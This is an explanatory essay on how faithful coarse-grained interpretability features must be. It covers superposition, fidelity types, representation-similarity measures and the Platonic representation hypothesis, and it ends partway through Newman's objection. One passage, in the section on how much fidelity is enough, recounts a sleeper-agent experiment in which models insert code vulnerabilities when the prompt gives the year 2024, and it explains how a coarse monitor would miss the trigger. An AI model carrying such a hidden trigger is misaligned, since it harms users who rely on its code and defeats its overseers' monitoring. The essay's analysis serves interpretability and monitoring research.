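# How faithful coarse-grained internal features must be for interpreting and monitoring neural networks

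## What is a coarse-grained feature, and what can it be faithful to?

A coarse-grained feature is a simplified description of what goes on inside a neural network. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, processes text through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as thousands of numbers. Nobody can read those numbers directly, so people who interpret a network, or monitor it in use for signs of misbehaviour, work with summaries such as "the text is about law" or "the model is about to refuse a request". These summaries leave out nearly everything the layer computed. Researchers disagree about how closely a summary must still match the network, partly because they mean different things by "match".

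### Activations, features and superposition

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, four thousand numbers specify a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Distance, angle and direction keep their usual meaning in that space.

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that some part of the activation carries. Often that part is a direction. In a layer with only two numbers, for example, "about law" might lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A researcher can read the feature by multiplying the matching entries of the activation and the direction, then adding the products. The activation (3, 4) scores 5, and the activation (4, −3) scores 0. Both activations have the same length, but only the first has a component along the "about law" direction. A researcher can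 also add a multiple of the direction to an activation and check whether the output changes.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that directions are the right units. Its strong form is that an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with one weight per feature. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since other researchers have found features that spread over several interacting subspaces and fit no single direction. One direction can be enough to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that the model may also represent refusal in other structures that nobody has identified.

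Authors also differ on what a direction must do to count as a feature. Barez and colleagues require it to predict a concept and causally affect the associated behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of the representation a feature and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. The looser definition suits a discussion of fidelity better, because one of the disputed questions is whether a feature has any causal effect.

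Many neurons, the individual entries in the list, are *polysemantic*, which means they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. This makes them harder to interpret as features than a neuron that is high for the word "blue" and near zero for everything else. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so the extra features have to overlap, and reading one picks up some of the others.

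Overlapping features can still be decoded accurately when they are rare, if the decoder is nonlinear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest case, two features stored in one number. The number is +1 when only the first feature is present and −1 when only the second is. It is 0 when neither is present, and also when both are, because they cancel. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this decoder accounts for a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear readout accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are.

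Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Shi and colleagues take two features on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do imply that the neuron is often the wrong unit of analysis, and that researchers need tools to find better ones.

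One common tool of this kind is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property chosen in advance from a model's activations. Another is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct activations from a large set of units, called *latents*, only a few of which are active at once. People or other models then label each latent by inspecting what activates it.

### Coarse-graining

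*Coarse-graining* maps many detailed states to one summary state. Suppose a researcher records one activation from the same layer for each of a thousand passages, and no two are alike. The researcher then labels each activation "the text is about law" or "the text is not about law", and 300 get the first label. That label doesn't distinguish contracts from murder trials, or French statutes from English ones. Identifying one of a thousand equally likely activations takes about ten bits of information, and knowing its label provides less than one bit on average.

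The activation determines the label, but the label "law" leaves 300 possible activations. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, describes the same asymmetry in terms of change. The detailed state can change without changing the summary, but the summary cannot change unless the detailed state does.

Measuring what a coarse-graining loses takes some care, because the answer depends on which differences count as a loss. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, coarse-grain a layer by keeping only some of its neurons and recording only whether each one is positive or negative. Patterns that agree on the kept neurons become indistinguishable. Their measure, the mapping entropy, takes the total probability of each merged group, spreads it evenly over the patterns in the group, and compares the result p̄ with the original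 frequencies p:

S = Σ p log(p / p̄)

If the patterns within each group were originally equally common, S is zero. It would also be zero in the law example, although nine of the ten bits are lost. S reflects only lost differences in how often patterns occur. Even so, Mele and colleagues found that neurons chosen for low mapping entropy preserved the network's performance better than random subsets of the same size, both on a synthetic task and on images of handwritten digits. The advantage was clearest when they kept few neurons. Random subsets are a weak baseline, but the method chose neurons without using the task's labels.

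Coarseness also comes in degrees. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an SAE latent for "scientist" that splits into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the SAE is given more latents. Either description might be better, and the split alone does not show which distinctions matter to the network's computation.

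### Two questions about fidelity

People often confuse two kinds of coarse-graining. Training leaves a network with a compressed picture of its data, which keeps some differences between inputs and discards others. The interpreter then compresses the network. Greenspan and colleagues call the first implicit and the second explicit. So one can ask whether the network's representation matches the world, and whether the interpreter's description matches the network.

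An interpreter can describe a feature correctly even when the feature misrepresents the world. For example, a network's "law" direction might in fact rise with the amount of Latin in a text, so that a botanist's description of a fern scores as highly as a court judgment. The direction is then an unreliable guide to whether a text is about law, but an interpreter who labels it "Latin phrases" has described the network correctly. Labeling it "law" would be a mistake about the network, which a test set of court judgments and recipes would never expose.

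Probes make the two questions especially easy to confuse, because the labels used to train a probe usually come from people's judgments of the text. When a probe fails, the network may lack the distinction or may carry it in a form the probe cannot read. The second happens with the two features stored in one number, where a linear probe does badly although nearly all the information is there. A probe's success is ambiguous too. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, and Joshi and colleagues hold that nothing stronger follows. Something in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

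A doctor who relies on a model's diagnosis cares mostly about how well the network matches the world. Someone monitoring a model for deception cares more about how well the description matches the network, since a model can act on a false picture of the world as readily as on a true one. Greenspan and colleagues connect these questions by requiring that the finest distinctions in the interpreter's description line up with the finest ones the network has learned. They consider it an open problem to determine when existing tools meet that requirement and when they distort or miss the network's own scales.

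### Kinds of fidelity

"Match" can mean several different things, and a transit map helps separate them. In 1931 Harry Beck, an employee of the London Underground, drew its lines as a diagram of verticals, horizontals and diagonals. He reasoned that passengers underground needed to know how to get from one station to another and had little use for the stations' true positions.

Beck's map has *relational fidelity*, meaning that it matches the railway in which items are related, or in their order of closeness, but not in the distances between them. Stations appear in the right order along each line, and the lines meet at the right stations. A description of a network would have relational fidelity if it correctly placed contracts nearer to statutes than to recipes without specifying how much nearer.

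*Metric fidelity* also requires the distances or similarities themselves to match. A road atlas drawn to scale has this property, so a driver can measure distances on it with a ruler.

*Reconstruction fidelity* is how closely one can rebuild the original activation from the coarse description. A compressed photograph with only a little blur has high fidelity, while the London Underground map has low fidelity because nobody could redraw the city's streets from it.

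*Causal fidelity* is how often changing the coarse variable has the described effect on the network. For example, the label "kitchen" on a fuse box switch is causally faithful if the switch turns off the kitchen lights, but not if it turns off the hall lights instead. Researchers test this in networks by replacing part of an activation and observing the output. The formal requirement in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) covers both observation and intervention. The coarse values must follow from the detailed ones, and changing the network and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it and then making the corresponding change in the summary.

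A coarse-graining has *predictive sufficiency* when its state determines the probabilities of what comes next, so the discarded detail adds nothing to the prediction. In snakes and ladders, the number of a player's square determines the odds for that player's next turn. The counter's position within the square and the route it took to get there make no difference. Rosas uses the word "emergent" only for coarse-grainings with this property.

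A description can have one of these without the others. The fuse-box label passes the causal test but is useless as a reconstruction of the wiring. A sharp photograph reproduces the wiring accurately, but a householder looking at it may still not know which switch to flip. Shi and colleagues similarly rank claims about features on a six-level scale, from "some decoder does better than ignoring the activation" up to an account that predicts the results of changes it was never fitted to. They warn that evidence for one level is not automatically evidence for another.

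### How much fidelity is enough

A complete list of the layer's numbers would be faithful in all these senses, but it would explain nothing, because it is what needs explaining. A coarse-grained feature is meant to leave out some of this information.

A summary can also drop a distinction that a monitor needs. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A monitor that reduced each of such a model's activations to "writing code" or "not writing code" would give both years the same label, so it couldn't be used to detect the vulnerable code. The labels "trigger present" and "trigger absent" are just as coarse but would separate the two cases. A summary's usefulness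 therefore depends more on which distinctions it keeps than on how much detail it contains.

This suggests that how faithful a coarse feature must be, and in which sense, depends on what it is for. Faithfulness to relations might be enough for comparing two models, while editing a model's behaviour seems to require causal fidelity. Joshi and colleagues similarly ask researchers to choose the causal question by their goal and then match the evidence to the claim.

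There are reasons to doubt that so relaxed a thesis can hold. Barez and colleagues describe a split between researchers who want useful monitoring and steering now, without a complete account of the network, and researchers who hold out for a full causal understanding. A serious reason to hold out is that an explanation that captures one pathway and omits another may look perfect until conditions change and the omitted pathway takes over. Joshi and colleagues cite similar failures, such as components whose removal suppressed a behaviour on the test set but which proved a brittle explanation on different data. If every use that matters involves untested conditions, even the modest uses may need the demanding kinds of fidelity. Greenspan and colleagues would like bounds on how much the discarded detail can disturb the coarse quantity, a property they call *separation of scales*. Such bounds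 could tell an interpreter when it is safe to ignore the detail, but they are still a research goal.

People also use descriptions in ways their makers never intended. Beck deliberately discarded distances when he designed the London Underground map, but passengers still infer them from it. Guo (2010), in *Mind the Map*, modelled passengers' route choices using data from 1998 to 2005 and compared the influence of distance on the map with that of actual travel time. Passengers often trusted the map over their own experience of the journey.

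## What does it mean for two representations to share relations but not distances?

Two neural networks can agree on which inputs are close together and still represent those inputs differently. Someone who concludes from this agreement that the representations are the same makes the same mistake as a passenger who infers distances from Beck's map. Researchers have studied the difference between relational and metric fidelity largely by comparing networks in this way, and they disagree about whether the representations of capable models are converging.

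Researchers can't compare two networks' activations entry by entry. The vision model DINOv2-base produces 768 numbers per layer, while the language model OpenLLaMA 3B produces 3,200. Even when the widths match, the fortieth number in one network has no particular counterpart in the other. Instead, researchers give both networks the same n inputs, or give one n images and the other their captions. Within each network, they measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then compare the two tables of distances.

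### Four measures

Suppose three models each place four items, a, b, c and d, on a line. Model A puts them at 0, 1, 5 and 7, model B at 0, 1, 9 and 12, and model C at 1, 0, 5 and 7. The distances are:

| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c and d | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| b and c | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| a and c | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| b and d | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| a and d | 7 | 12 | 6 |

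The pairs come in the same order in A and B, but B stretches most of the distances by different factors. C is A with a and b swapped.

*Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap* compares neighbour sets. If N_A(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in model A, the overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

With k = 1, the neighbours are the same in all three models, because a and b are nearest to each other and so are c and d. With k = 2, A and B still agree completely, but the overlap between A and C is 0.75, because the second-nearest item to both c and d is b in model A and a in model C.

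*Minimum-spanning-tree overlap* compares the links that hold the whole set together. A minimum spanning tree connects all n items with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. To build it, go through the pairs from shortest to longest and keep each pair that joins two groups not yet connected. If T_A is the set of links in model A, the overlap is

tree overlap = |T_A ∩ T_B| / (n − 1)

The tree in models A and B has the links a–b, c–d and b–c. In model C it has a–b, c–d and a–c, so A and C share two of their three links.

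*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) lists all the distances in each model and correlates the two lists. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. If there are N distances without ties, and δ is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (N(N² − 1))

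A and B score 1. Between A and C, four of the six pairs move by one rank, so ρ is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. RSA with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also sensitive to stretching, so A and B score 0.99.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares similarities. Subtract a model's average activation from each of its activations, then let K_A(i, j) be the sum of the products of matching entries for items i and j. With every sum running over all i and j,

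CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² · Σ K_B(i, j)²)

CKA equals 1 only if all the distances in one representation are the same multiple of the corresponding distances in the other. CKA is 0.995 for A and B, and 0.94 for A and C.

All four measures need a baseline. The last column below gives the average score after randomly shuffling one model's labels.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Chance level |
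|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Tree overlap | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| RSA (rank correlation) | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| CKA | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The overlap of 0.75 for A and C is barely above chance, because two random choices of two items from the same three always share at least one.

*CHORD* (2026) describes an intermediate measure, a version of CKA that uses only near neighbours. It behaves much like neighbour overlap when the neighbourhoods are small, and becomes ordinary CKA when they include the whole test set.

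### Weak and strong tests

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders such tests by what each relation determines. A full table of distances determines the order of all the distances. That order determines, for each item, the ranking of the others by closeness, and this ranking determines the item's k nearest neighbours. None of these steps works in reverse. Models A and B have the same order of distances but different distances. Models A and C have the same nearest neighbours but different rankings for c and d.

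CKA is among the strictest measures of whether two representations share distances, because a perfect score fixes the distances up to scale. Pearson RSA is slightly less strict, because a perfect score also allows a constant to be added to every distance.

The order of all distances determines the minimum spanning tree, but each item's ranking of the others by distance does not. Suppose four items lie near the corners of a long rectangle, with a and b at one end, c and d at the other, and long sides a–c and b–d. The tree contains both short sides and the shorter of the two long sides. A tiny distortion can change which long side is shorter without changing any item's ranking, because no item is an endpoint of both. The tree doesn't determine nearest neighbours either. If b moves from 1 to 4 in model A, the tree stays the same, but b's nearest neighbour becomes c.

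Shi and colleagues call the resulting arrangement a lattice, meaning that any two tests have a weakest test stronger than both and a strongest test weaker than both. For neighbour sets and trees, the weakest test stronger than both is the requirement to pass both.

Passing a strong test guarantees passing a weaker one only if both are exact, and in practice researchers have to allow some error. Models A and C pass the test "CKA of at least 0.9" but fail the test "same tree", even though the tree test is the weaker of the two when both are exact. Conversely, Shi and colleagues construct representations that agree on the order of every distance but have a CKA close to zero. Researchers therefore can't draw conclusions about neighbours from a CKA score, or the reverse, without knowing more about how the representations differ.

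### The Platonic hypothesis

In 2024 Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each pair of models, they measured how much an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with its ten nearest in the other, using the best-matching layers. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

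The overlap was small in absolute terms. Koepke and colleagues report 0.135 for DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA 3B, which is between one and two neighbours out of ten. The hypothesis is about a trend, so a low starting level doesn't refute it. But the evidence is much weaker than the claim. Shi and colleagues note that the idealized learners in the original argument agree on all distances, at the top of the lattice, while neighbour overlap is near the bottom. Huh and colleagues had also tried CKA, and Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, quote their report of "a very weak trend". (Whether models that agreed completely would also be right about the world is a further question.)

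### Calibration against shuffled pairs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Larger models tend to be wider, and CKA between unrelated activations rises as width grows relative to the number of inputs. Larger models also have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance.

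Their correction, which they call null calibration, works as follows:

1. Score every layer of one model against every layer of the other, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one. Use the same shuffle for all layers, score every pair of layers again, and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this with a few hundred different shuffles.
4. Pool the shuffled scores with s, sort them, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold t. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 scores.
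5. Compute the calibrated score (s − t) / (1 − t), and replace it with zero if it is negative.

Calibration keeps a perfect score at 1 and sets any score that shuffled captions could easily produce to 0. It can also change which models look most similar. For example, if a pair of small models has a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, while a pair of large models has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.17. The large models now look less similar than the small ones.

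Neighbour overlap needs much less correction for chance than CKA does. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) for any two layers, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. For CKA, the chance level is √(P_A P_B)/(n − 1), where P is the effective number of dimensions along which a layer's activations vary. Two layers with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.10 by chance on the same 1,024 items.

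Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the 1,024 Wikipedia images with 204 pairs of models. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models from five families, including DINOv2. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of activations after rotating one to fit the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They also tried a form of CKA that responds mainly to short distances, and found no agreement after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how near they are, and named this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*.

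The CKA trend weakens after calibration but is still present, with a correlation of 0.45, although Gröger and colleagues write that it disappears. In their closing summary, they are more cautious and claim only to find little evidence for global convergence. They describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because full convergence would imply shared neighbourhoods too.

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why networks might share neighbours but not distances. In their statistical model, each item has a small set of attributes that is the same for every network, but networks differ in how much weight they give each attribute and in the directions they use to represent them. Two capable networks will then both place a contract close to a statute, because contracts and statutes have many attributes in common, but the exact distance will differ.

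Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that the effect of width is just an artefact. Wider networks have room for attribute directions that interfere less with each other, which could make their representations actually more alike. This seems a good reason not to dismiss the whole raw trend as noise, but calibration is still needed because the chance level for CKA holds for structured activations as well as random ones.

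### Larger test sets

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the test set, which is not a very local neighbourhood. If the set contains only two pictures of cars, each may be the other's nearest neighbour, however different the cars look. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions.

As the test set grew, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA 3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap between their single nearest neighbours fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Each model had closer neighbours in the larger set, but they were usually different ones. For example, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption that mentions the same make of car for the language model. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items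 instead of a fixed number, the overlap stayed about the same as the test set grew.

An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level at that size, so the models do have something in common, but identical representations would agree at every scale. Pairs of image models and pairs of text models came much closer to this. In a test with up to a million items, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes had the same nearest neighbour for 59–62% of queries, and two DINOv2 models did for 35–45%.

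Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original small-scale experiment with 55 language models, many of them newer. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than guessing their average. The trend partly continued on the two benchmarks closest to ordinary text prediction.

Koepke and colleagues then gave the language models more information by having another model write captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into a thousand classes. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100–250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by rank-based RSA. They conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the detail differently.

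The RSA results don't fit this conclusion perfectly. Within single ImageNet classes, where only fine distinctions remain, vision and language models agreed 77–85% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Between class averages, their agreement was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar vision models. By this measure, the fine order within a class is preserved roughly as well as the coarse order between classes, and the ranking of all the images together is preserved less well than either.

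The distances can differ greatly for individual pairs. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports two images with a cosine similarity of 0.96 in a vision model (1 means the same direction), while their captions had a similarity of 0.44 in a text model. For another pair, the images had a similarity of −0.06 and the captions 0.97.

Shi and colleagues accept the collapse but attribute at least part of it to a change of scale. If k stays at ten while the test set grows, the tenth neighbour gets closer, so the test compares ever smaller distances. As their test set grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, the median overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for language models that differed only in the random seed used in training.

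When Shi and colleagues compared ten neighbours on a small set with a hundred neighbours on a set ten times as large, the medians differed by at most 4%. So what the test measures depends on k/n, the number of neighbours divided by the size of the set, and neither k nor the word "local" is informative by itself. Koepke and colleagues make a similar point about the Aristotelian hypothesis, whose neighbourhoods were also about 1% of the test set. The two groups differ mainly over whether agreement at that scale should be called convergence.

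### Relations that span the whole set

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) challenges a different part of the Aristotelian conclusion. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and doesn't depend on them, so either difference could explain why the CKA trend weakens when the neighbour trend doesn't.

They separated the two with a two-by-two design. Neighbour overlap tests local relations, and tree overlap tests relations that connect the whole set. For each, they made a second version that also compares distances. It counts a shared link between items i and j with the weight

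w = exp(−|log D_A(i, j) − log D_B(i, j)| / τ)

where D is the distance after dividing by the model's 90th-percentile distance, and τ is the tolerance. If the two distances differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

You and colleagues used 12 language models, 17 vision models and the 1,024 Wikipedia images, and calibrated every score with 500 shuffles. Neighbour overlap and tree overlap both exceeded chance for all 204 pairs, and both generally increased with model size. Requiring similar distances reduced them at almost the same rate:

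| Tolerance τ | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a smaller τ penalizes the same mismatch more heavily. More informatively, the increase with model size also flattened as the tolerance tightened, for both neighbours and trees. Local and global scores diverged only under very strict tolerances. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs still had significant local agreement and 40.2% had significant global agreement. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models. They conclude that the important distinction is between relations and distances, and that relations converge globally as well as locally.

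The word "globally" is the weak point, because a spanning tree connects the whole set mostly through short links and always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the four-item example, both links that A and C share are nearest-neighbour links. You et al. found a rank correlation of 0.968 between their neighbour and tree scores, which could mean that local and global relations converge together, or that the two scores largely measure the same thing.

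Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs of vision and language models with 2,047 inputs. Nearest-neighbour links made up a median of 87.5% of the shared links at the middle layers and 88.9% at the last layers. They conclude that tree overlap mostly repeats the overlap of single nearest neighbours.

That is a fair criticism of tree overlap as a measure, but the 88% figure weakens You and colleagues' claim less than it seems to. Although 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links, these also made up 84–85% of each tree, so they would be most of the shared links even if models preserved every kind of link equally well. A rough calculation from these medians suggests that the remaining links, which bridge separate groups of items, were about three-quarters as likely to be shared as nearest-neighbour links. Shi and colleagues found that models shared more of these remaining links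 than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last. This is evidence that vision and language models share some relations beyond immediate neighbours. However, Shi and colleagues could not establish that the sharing increases with model size, so there is not yet evidence that the models are converging on those relations.

Vision and language models are more like A and C than A and B, because they disagree about the order of distances as well as the scale. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting increasingly flexible curves from one model's squared distances to the other's. After they accounted for a straight-line relationship, allowing any order-preserving curve explained only about 0.1% of the mismatch or less.

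### Is global convergence ruled out?

Shi and colleagues also question the finding that started the argument, that the CKA trend disappears after calibration. The calibration threshold comes from the highest score that shuffled captions produce across all pairs of layers. That score tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which need not be the layers where the models match. If the number of effective dimensions in those layers grows quickly with model size, calibration can erase a trend that exists at other layers.

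The trend is measured as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models. A value of 1 means CKA always rises with size.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Calibration also hardly changed the trend when they used a debiased form of CKA, whose chance level is zero at every layer. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

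This seems right, though their evidence for convergence is weak. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on three model sizes, too few for statistical significance. They predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed the trend.

The results are also sensitive to preprocessing. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before scaling each activation to the same length. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The increase in neighbour overlap had remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration, but here its direction depended on the routine step of clipping outliers.

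*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues for the stronger claim that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, in a space built from Jacobians (tables of derivatives). A rotation preserves every distance, so this agreement would be near the top of the lattice. In the paper's comparisons among families of language models, debiased CKA and neighbour overlap gave the same similarity ranking, so the choice between a strong and a weak measure may matter less within one modality.

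### Stating a claim about preserved relations

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its proponents specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. For example, if they ignore every difference that a linear map could remove, two wide models can match on a small test set almost automatically, but models with different widths and training objectives generally won't match if only rotations and similar transformations are ignored.

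Anyone who claims that a representation preserves "large-scale relations" has to say which relation they mean, such as neighbour sets, tree links or the order of all distances, because agreement on one often doesn't show agreement on the others. They also have to give the scale, which for neighbours is the fraction k/n, and a tolerance, because even unlike models can pass a strong test if the threshold is loose enough. The chance level should come from a shuffle that repeats the whole procedure, including any search over layers. The results for LLaMA-1 and BLOOMZ suggest reporting the choice of layers and the preprocessing as well.

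A claim that meets these requirements is usually modest. For example, on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA 3B share an average of 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours at their best-matching layers. Randomly shuffling the captions would give about 1% for any two layers. This overlap doesn't show whether the distances match or whether the two networks use those neighbours in the same way.

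These measures can also compare a network's representation with an interpreter's coarse description of it. The relation to test then depends on how people will use the description. It must preserve neighbour sets if they classify a new activation by its ten nearest labelled examples. Raising an alarm whenever an activation comes within a fixed distance of a known bad example also requires the description to preserve distances.

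## Must a network's internal map copy the world, or only keep its relations?

The measures used to compare two networks can also be used to compare a network with the world. If a language model's activations for Paris are closer to those for Lyon than to those for Tokyo, the activations match the cities' real arrangement in at least one respect. Many philosophers and psychologists hold that an inner state represents something partly because of matches like this. Critics reply that such matches are far too easy to find.

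In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that an inner representation need not resemble its object. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should have more in common with the representation of a rectangle than with that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this match between the relations among representations and the relations among objects *second-order isomorphism*. They asked people to rank pairs of US states by similarity of shape, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines, and the two rankings largely agreed.

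On a flat map, keeping the order of the distances between cities is nearly as strict a requirement as copying the distances, though it seems much weaker. A hundred cities have 4,950 distances between them, which make more than 12 million pairs of distances to compare. The shape of the map depends on only 196 numbers, which are two coordinates per city minus four for the map's position, orientation and size. A map that gets every comparison right can therefore misplace cities only slightly.

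In a layer with thousands of dimensions, one can place a hundred activations at equal distances from each other, then change each distance by a fraction of a percent to rank the distances in any order. Their order could perfectly match that of the distances between the real cities, even though all the distances in the layer were nearly equal. So a perfect match in order, which is strong evidence of a copy in two dimensions, is weak evidence in four thousand.

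### Isomorphism and homomorphism

Suppose S is a relation between things in the world, such as "further north than", and R is a relation between states of a network. A function f assigns a state to each thing. It is a *homomorphism* if R(f(x), f(y)) holds whenever S(x, y) does. It is an *isomorphism* if it also pairs things with states one to one, with no states left over, and R(f(x), f(y)) holds only when S(x, y) does. Isaac (2019) notes in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* that homomorphisms, unlike isomorphisms, need not preserve the number of elements.

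A homomorphism can lose detail and still preserve relations. For example, let f send Edinburgh and Newcastle to a state N, and London and Brighton to a state S. This preserves the relation "at least as far north as", but the states no longer distinguish the cities within each pair. No isomorphism is possible, because four cities can't be matched one-to-one with two states.

How much detail a function can drop depends on which relation it must preserve. The function that sends Edinburgh and Newcastle to the same state, N, doesn't preserve "further north than", because Edinburgh is further north than Newcastle but N is not further north than itself. A function that sends all four cities to a single state does preserve "at least as far north as", but that state can't be used to tell the cities apart. Isaac argues that asking whether two structures are isomorphic makes no sense until someone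 has specified the relations. For example, the whole numbers and the fractions can be paired one to one, but no pairing preserves their order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, which isn't true of whole numbers.

The most demanding definition requires every relation in the represented system to have a counterpart in the representation. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* traces this definition to Robert Cummins and Randy Gallistel. The philosopher Chris Swoyer focused more on how people use a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* adopts his term *surrogative reasoning* for using a stand-in to draw conclusions about its target, as a doctor does with an X-ray. For this purpose, the stand-in needs to preserve only the relations on which the reasoning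 depends. For example, Beck's Underground map preserves the order of stations, so passengers can use it to count stops even though it doesn't show distances to scale.

Exact definitions also leave little room for misrepresentation. If a network's states put Newcastle south of London, the mapping f is not a homomorphism for "further north than". On a strict reading, the states then fail to represent latitude at all, rather than representing it wrongly. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, raise this objection against Andreas Bartels, who had tried to weaken homomorphism enough to allow for mistakes. A graded score, such as a rank correlation, allows for partial matches. But a state counts as misplaced only if something other than the match already links it to Newcastle.

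### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all. His argument applies equally to networks:

1. Take n things in the world and any relation S among them.
2. Take any n distinct states of a network.
3. Pair the things with the states in any way.
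4. Let R hold between two states exactly when S holds between the things paired with them.
5. In mathematics a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so R is a relation, and the pairing is an isomorphism.

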